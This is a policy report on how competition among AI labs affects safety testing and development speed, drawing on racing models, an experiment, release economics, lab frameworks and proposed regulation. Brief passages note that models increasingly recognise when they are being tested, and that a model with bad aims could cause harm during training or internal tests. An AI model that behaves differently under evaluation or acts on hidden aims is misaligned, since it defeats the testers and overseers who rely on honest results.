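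The labs race because each weighs a month's delay by its own gains and losses. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, where a 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to 1.39. Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it cut this hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab would require a cut of about 0.083. It counts only a third of the danger it causes, which triples the threshold to 0.0075, and its chance of winning the prize adds another 0.075.

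If only one lab adopts the common rule's share, risk falls only 27 percent as much as it does when the rule binds everyone. The lab's rivals slow down somewhat but still use over a third of their computing power for research. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from a voluntary accord that doesn't limit speed.

The conclusion that a common rule would slow the labs is more robust than the exact numbers. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and a racing lab requires a cut in hazard about 7 times as large as the common rule does, instead of 33 times. But if a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model makes labs settle on the assumed 50 percent. The model also leaves out revenue earned during the race and keeps each lab's research share constant, so labs can't respond to each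 other's progress.

In Gan's model, labs speed up when safety research improves, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. Making the research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Stafford and colleagues describe a stronger form of this response.

The political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. Their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed and the danger rises. With enough firms, they all keep racing even though each expects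 AGI to leave it worse off on average. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

In their model, when a firm credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because once the firm has persuaded its rivals to slow down, it is tempted to speed up.

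Gan finds that when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab has without it. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it has to be worth more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. A cautious leader may therefore get a single serious rival to slow down, but several rivals may speed up to take advantage.

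### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these theories predict. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them as competing companies, and analysed 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize.

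A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

Even in the 90 percent version, choosing unsafe occasionally gave a player a much higher expected score if the opponent played safe. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safe would tie and get 59 points each. A player who chose unsafe once would win by half a step but run a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Choosing unsafe every round would lower the expected score to 12 points. This helps explain why participants often played unsafe in every version.

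Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants played unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and people who took more risks in a separate task didn't play unsafe significantly more often. The researchers then looked for other patterns.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 80 percent (p = 0.002).

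The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play in the estimates.

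Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without competition. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a dangerous AI model can hurt people outside the race. The experiment is decent evidence that one player's risk-taking encourages another's, but only weak evidence that falling behind itself affects risk-taking.

### When only the release has to wait

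In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and the Chicago economists, and in the main model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, caution slows development itself. Delaying only the release erodes the leader's technological lead much less, so the remaining fear is mostly about losing sales.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that a leading model loses half of its revenue share within about 12 weeks on a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. The paper also reports that when a release puts an AI developer ahead of its main competitors, the developer's lead in capability shrinks more slowly, at a rate that would halve it in 12 to 17 months.

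The average decline is about 7 percent a week, so a model that launches four weeks late misses roughly a quarter of the total share it would have earned, assuming the delay doesn't change its share on any date after launch. The developer would recover some of this because its older models stay on sale, and the loss would be smaller among customers who switch less readily. It is still large enough to tempt a developer to skip a test.

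In the paper's release game, a cartel that maximised the developers' joint profits would release less often than competing developers. Developers could therefore gain by waiting together, even though each would lose by waiting alone. A planner who also counted customers' benefits would want more frequent releases. But the game includes no accidents, so its developers have no reason to test, and it can't show whether a testing period is worthwhile.

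Choi and colleagues include safety risk in their model of deployment timing and find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that uncertainty normally makes it worthwhile to delay an investment or deployment, but finds that the fear of a rival acting first can remove the benefit of waiting.

A small example, with invented figures, shows how beliefs affect the decision to test. Two developers finish equally good models at the same time, and each can test for four weeks or release immediately. Releasing while the rival tests gains a developer x. Testing while the rival releases costs it y, which may be larger than x if investors desert a company that seems to have fallen behind. Skipping the test adds a probability q of an accident that costs the developer C. If it thinks its rival will skip with probability b,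 skipping pays when

(1 − b) × x + b × y > q × C.

Suppose a developer gains x = 4 by skipping tests if its rival tests and y = 12 if its rival skips, and the expected cost of an accident, q × C, is 6. The developer does better to test if it is sure its rival will test, and to skip if it is sure its rival will skip. Skipping becomes the better choice once b, the probability it assigns to its rival skipping, is above 25 percent. If y were only 5, the developer would test whatever it believed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although its rivals were still releasing models, so it presumably thought the likely cost of releasing it was higher than the lost sales.

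Developers should find it easier to keep delaying releases than to keep slowing development, because nobody can hide a launch. A company that is still testing a finished model can respond to a rival's launch within days, which limits what the rival gains by going first. But the quickest response is to cut its own test short, so one early launch can end testing at both companies.

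## What has been done to make testing cost the leader less?

Competition has led some companies to loosen their safety promises and has probably shortened some of their tests. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, trying to keep its competitive edge, was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, when it had previously given them months. Published testing periods only partly support that report, since METR had more time to test GPT-5 in 2025 than it had for o1-preview in 2024.

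OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, gives another reason for faster tests. The company says it can now improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. An automated test can be quicker without being worse, so a short testing period doesn't prove that a company cut corners.

### Promises that depend on rivals

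OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, which can delay the release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. A development pause erodes the technological lead much faster than a release delay does.

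The policy also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

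The argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from a rival's model, holding back a model with a similar ability prevents little harm and still loses sales. The clause may also discourage rivals from releasing early, since they know OpenAI could respond. But it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If two careful developers both had this clause, neither could invoke it in response to the other, but a third company that released a dangerous model without safeguards would allow both to lower theirs to just above its level.

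In February 2026, Anthropic went further and gave up its unilateral commitments to pause. In 2023 it had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this commitment in a letter reproduced by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic objects, as before, that pausing alone would mainly change who is in front.

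Anthropic still held back Claude Mythos two months later, although its policy didn't require it to, so a company can delay a release without having promised to. But a developer that would test only if its competitors did has less reason to trust a competitor that has made no such promise.

### OpenAI's stricter rules

OpenAI instead tightened its safeguards in autumn 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, describes safeguards for three stages: research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows releases, and it gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

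The same document dates OpenAI's second training pause from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI gives no figure. If the full 11-day delay carried over to the next model, it would equal 22 percent of the seven weeks a leading model typically spends in first place. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had said earlier that month that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it.

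Some of the new requirements could slow OpenAI more than testing before release does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. If the documents aren't ready, training has to stop, and the leader loses a day of development for each day it waits. The leader can avoid this delay by preparing the documents during an earlier run.

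### Evaluators inside the company

Starting tests earlier is the simplest way to shorten a release delay. If evaluators begin s days before the model is ready, and what they learn still applies to the finished model, the earlier formula for the delay becomes

max(0, T + F − W − s) days,

where T is the length of the test, F the time for repairs and W the time the other launch work takes. Suppose the test takes 28 days, repairs take 7 and the other work takes 14. A developer that starts testing when the model is finished then waits 21 days. If the evaluators start two weeks earlier, it waits 7. Against an independent rival seven weeks behind, the loss of market lead falls from 43 percent to 14 percent.

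Evaluators who work inside the company can start before there is a release candidate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations that will do this: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic had given six METR staff employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them.

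Safety is another reason to test early. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable enough model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view.

The time saved will often be smaller than in the example. Developers keep changing a model until late in training, so evaluators have to repeat some tests on the final version. If evaluators find a serious fault halfway through a training run, the developer may have to stop the run, which pauses development instead of only delaying release. The developer would probably still lose less time than if the same fault were found after training.

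Developers could also shorten the tests by giving outside testers better access. Testers told Axios they often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. Raising the limit would take some of the developer's computing power but no time.

### The same wait for everyone

A testing period that applies to every developer protects a lead even if the tests can't be shortened, just as compulsory trials do for drug makers.

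The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming an independent rival seven weeks behind and a four-week test (roughly the EU's 20 business days) that delays the release by the full four weeks. It uses an invented value of 0.2 for p, the share of a delay that carries over to the next model.

| Arrangement | Market lead | Technological lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader tests, after finishing the model | 3 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
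| Only the leader tests, but half of the test takes place during development | 5 weeks | 6.6 weeks |
| Both test for four weeks | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Both must meet the same standard, which takes the leader 34% longer | 5.6 weeks | 6.7 weeks |

The last row is based on Stern's finding that the first medical device of its type waited 34 percent longer for approval than later ones. With a fixed testing period, the leader avoids this extra wait, but the period may end before the testers have settled what counts as proof of safety.

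A federal law could impose such a wait on all the leading American companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar proposal. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for dangers in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Private testers could do the work if the government licensed and inspected them.

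A rule requiring approval before release would take the decision away from the company that would lose sales by waiting. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such a decision. Under an approval rule, OpenAI also wouldn't have to wonder whether Anthropic or Google would skip the test.

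The wait is equal only if the regulator treats all companies alike. In the summer of 2026, the government kept Anthropic's best model from customers five days longer than OpenAI's, and an official who wanted to favour one company could make the difference much larger. Amodei therefore wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and would let the regulator block releases only because of the four dangers.

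OpenAI's position on compulsory testing is less clear. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

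### Agreements to slow development

Other proposals would slow the development of new models. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By IFP's count, more than 1,300 people had signed it. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

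The statement calls for the ability to slow down later but doesn't specify a speed. IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and suggests a narrower meaning. Under that meaning, researchers would identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to serving customers. Revenue from serving more customers could offset some of a paced company's commercial loss, but its next model would still be late.

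Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, argues that the danger is now so great that it is rational for a company to stop alone, without waiting for an agreement, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that above a certain level of risk, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival keeps racing. Thezvi was not yet convinced that the danger had reached that level.

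On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific mechanism in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to their models' capabilities, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that OpenAI argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

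OpenAI wants to measure capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4. A model that was trained on a text predicts it too well, so companies would need a test text that none of them had trained on.

A limit like this can shorten the lead much more than a common testing period, depending on how long followers have to wait. Suppose the leader reaches the limit at month 0 and its rival reaches it at month 4. The leader needs three months to prove its safeguards are good enough, so it moves on at month 3. If the rival also needs three months, it moves on at month 7, and the lead is still four months. If the rival can copy the leader's safeguards and prove them in one month, it moves on at month 5, and the lead falls to two months. If the rival ignores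 the limit, it passes at month 4, and the lead falls to one month.

The proposal therefore depends on whether rivals comply. OpenAI doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It plans to start anyway and has pledged to develop voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 also does little to solve this problem, because it doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model of competing labs, a voluntary accord without such a limit would barely slow them.

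### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law makes voluntary agreements risky. On September 18, less than a week after Amodei called for a slowdown and other chief executives agreed, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

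The customers' worry has some basis in theory, because in the release game described earlier, a cartel of developers would release models less often than is best for customers. If the companies chose the length of a delay themselves, a court would have trouble telling whether the delay was for safety or for profit.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests a consortium under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some antitrust protection when they cooperate under government supervision. According to thezvi, members could share safety practices, pay for an independent organisation to evaluate models, and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

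Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test methods or incident reports. An agreement to hold products back would need firmer protection, because it is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A testing period set by law avoids most of this difficulty, because companies can comply without agreeing with one another.

### Small firms, foreign rivals and empty tests

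Compulsory testing could protect large companies from smaller competitors. Tests costing $25 million hardly matter to a developer of the largest models, but they add 5 percent to the cost of a $500 million model. Exempting models trained with less computing power, as Amodei proposes, would spare most small developers. Testing would still burden a start-up trying to challenge the leaders directly, which has less money to cover its expenses while it waits.

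Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the problem of rivals that a rule doesn't cover. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." He was objecting to a pause in development rather than a release delay. Under an American testing law, the first row of the table would apply to an American company with a Chinese rival seven weeks behind, but the Chinese rivals measured so far are further behind than that.

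A test can also become a formality. Airlines flew the Boeing 737 MAX with regulatory approval, and a draft review found that Boeing had complied with the rules. Another problem for AI testers is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Good tests are also expensive to build. The head of one testing company said that a single unpublished software flaw, which it would need for a harder hacking test, can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

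Chan says many of the testers' difficulties arise because they depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors cover how to settle disputes and disclose conflicts of interest, but OpenAI can still redact confidential information and ask for reports to be published later. A legal right of access would make testers more independent. It would also make a common testing period more useful, because a developer that has to wait four weeks anyway gains nothing by giving its testers only three days.
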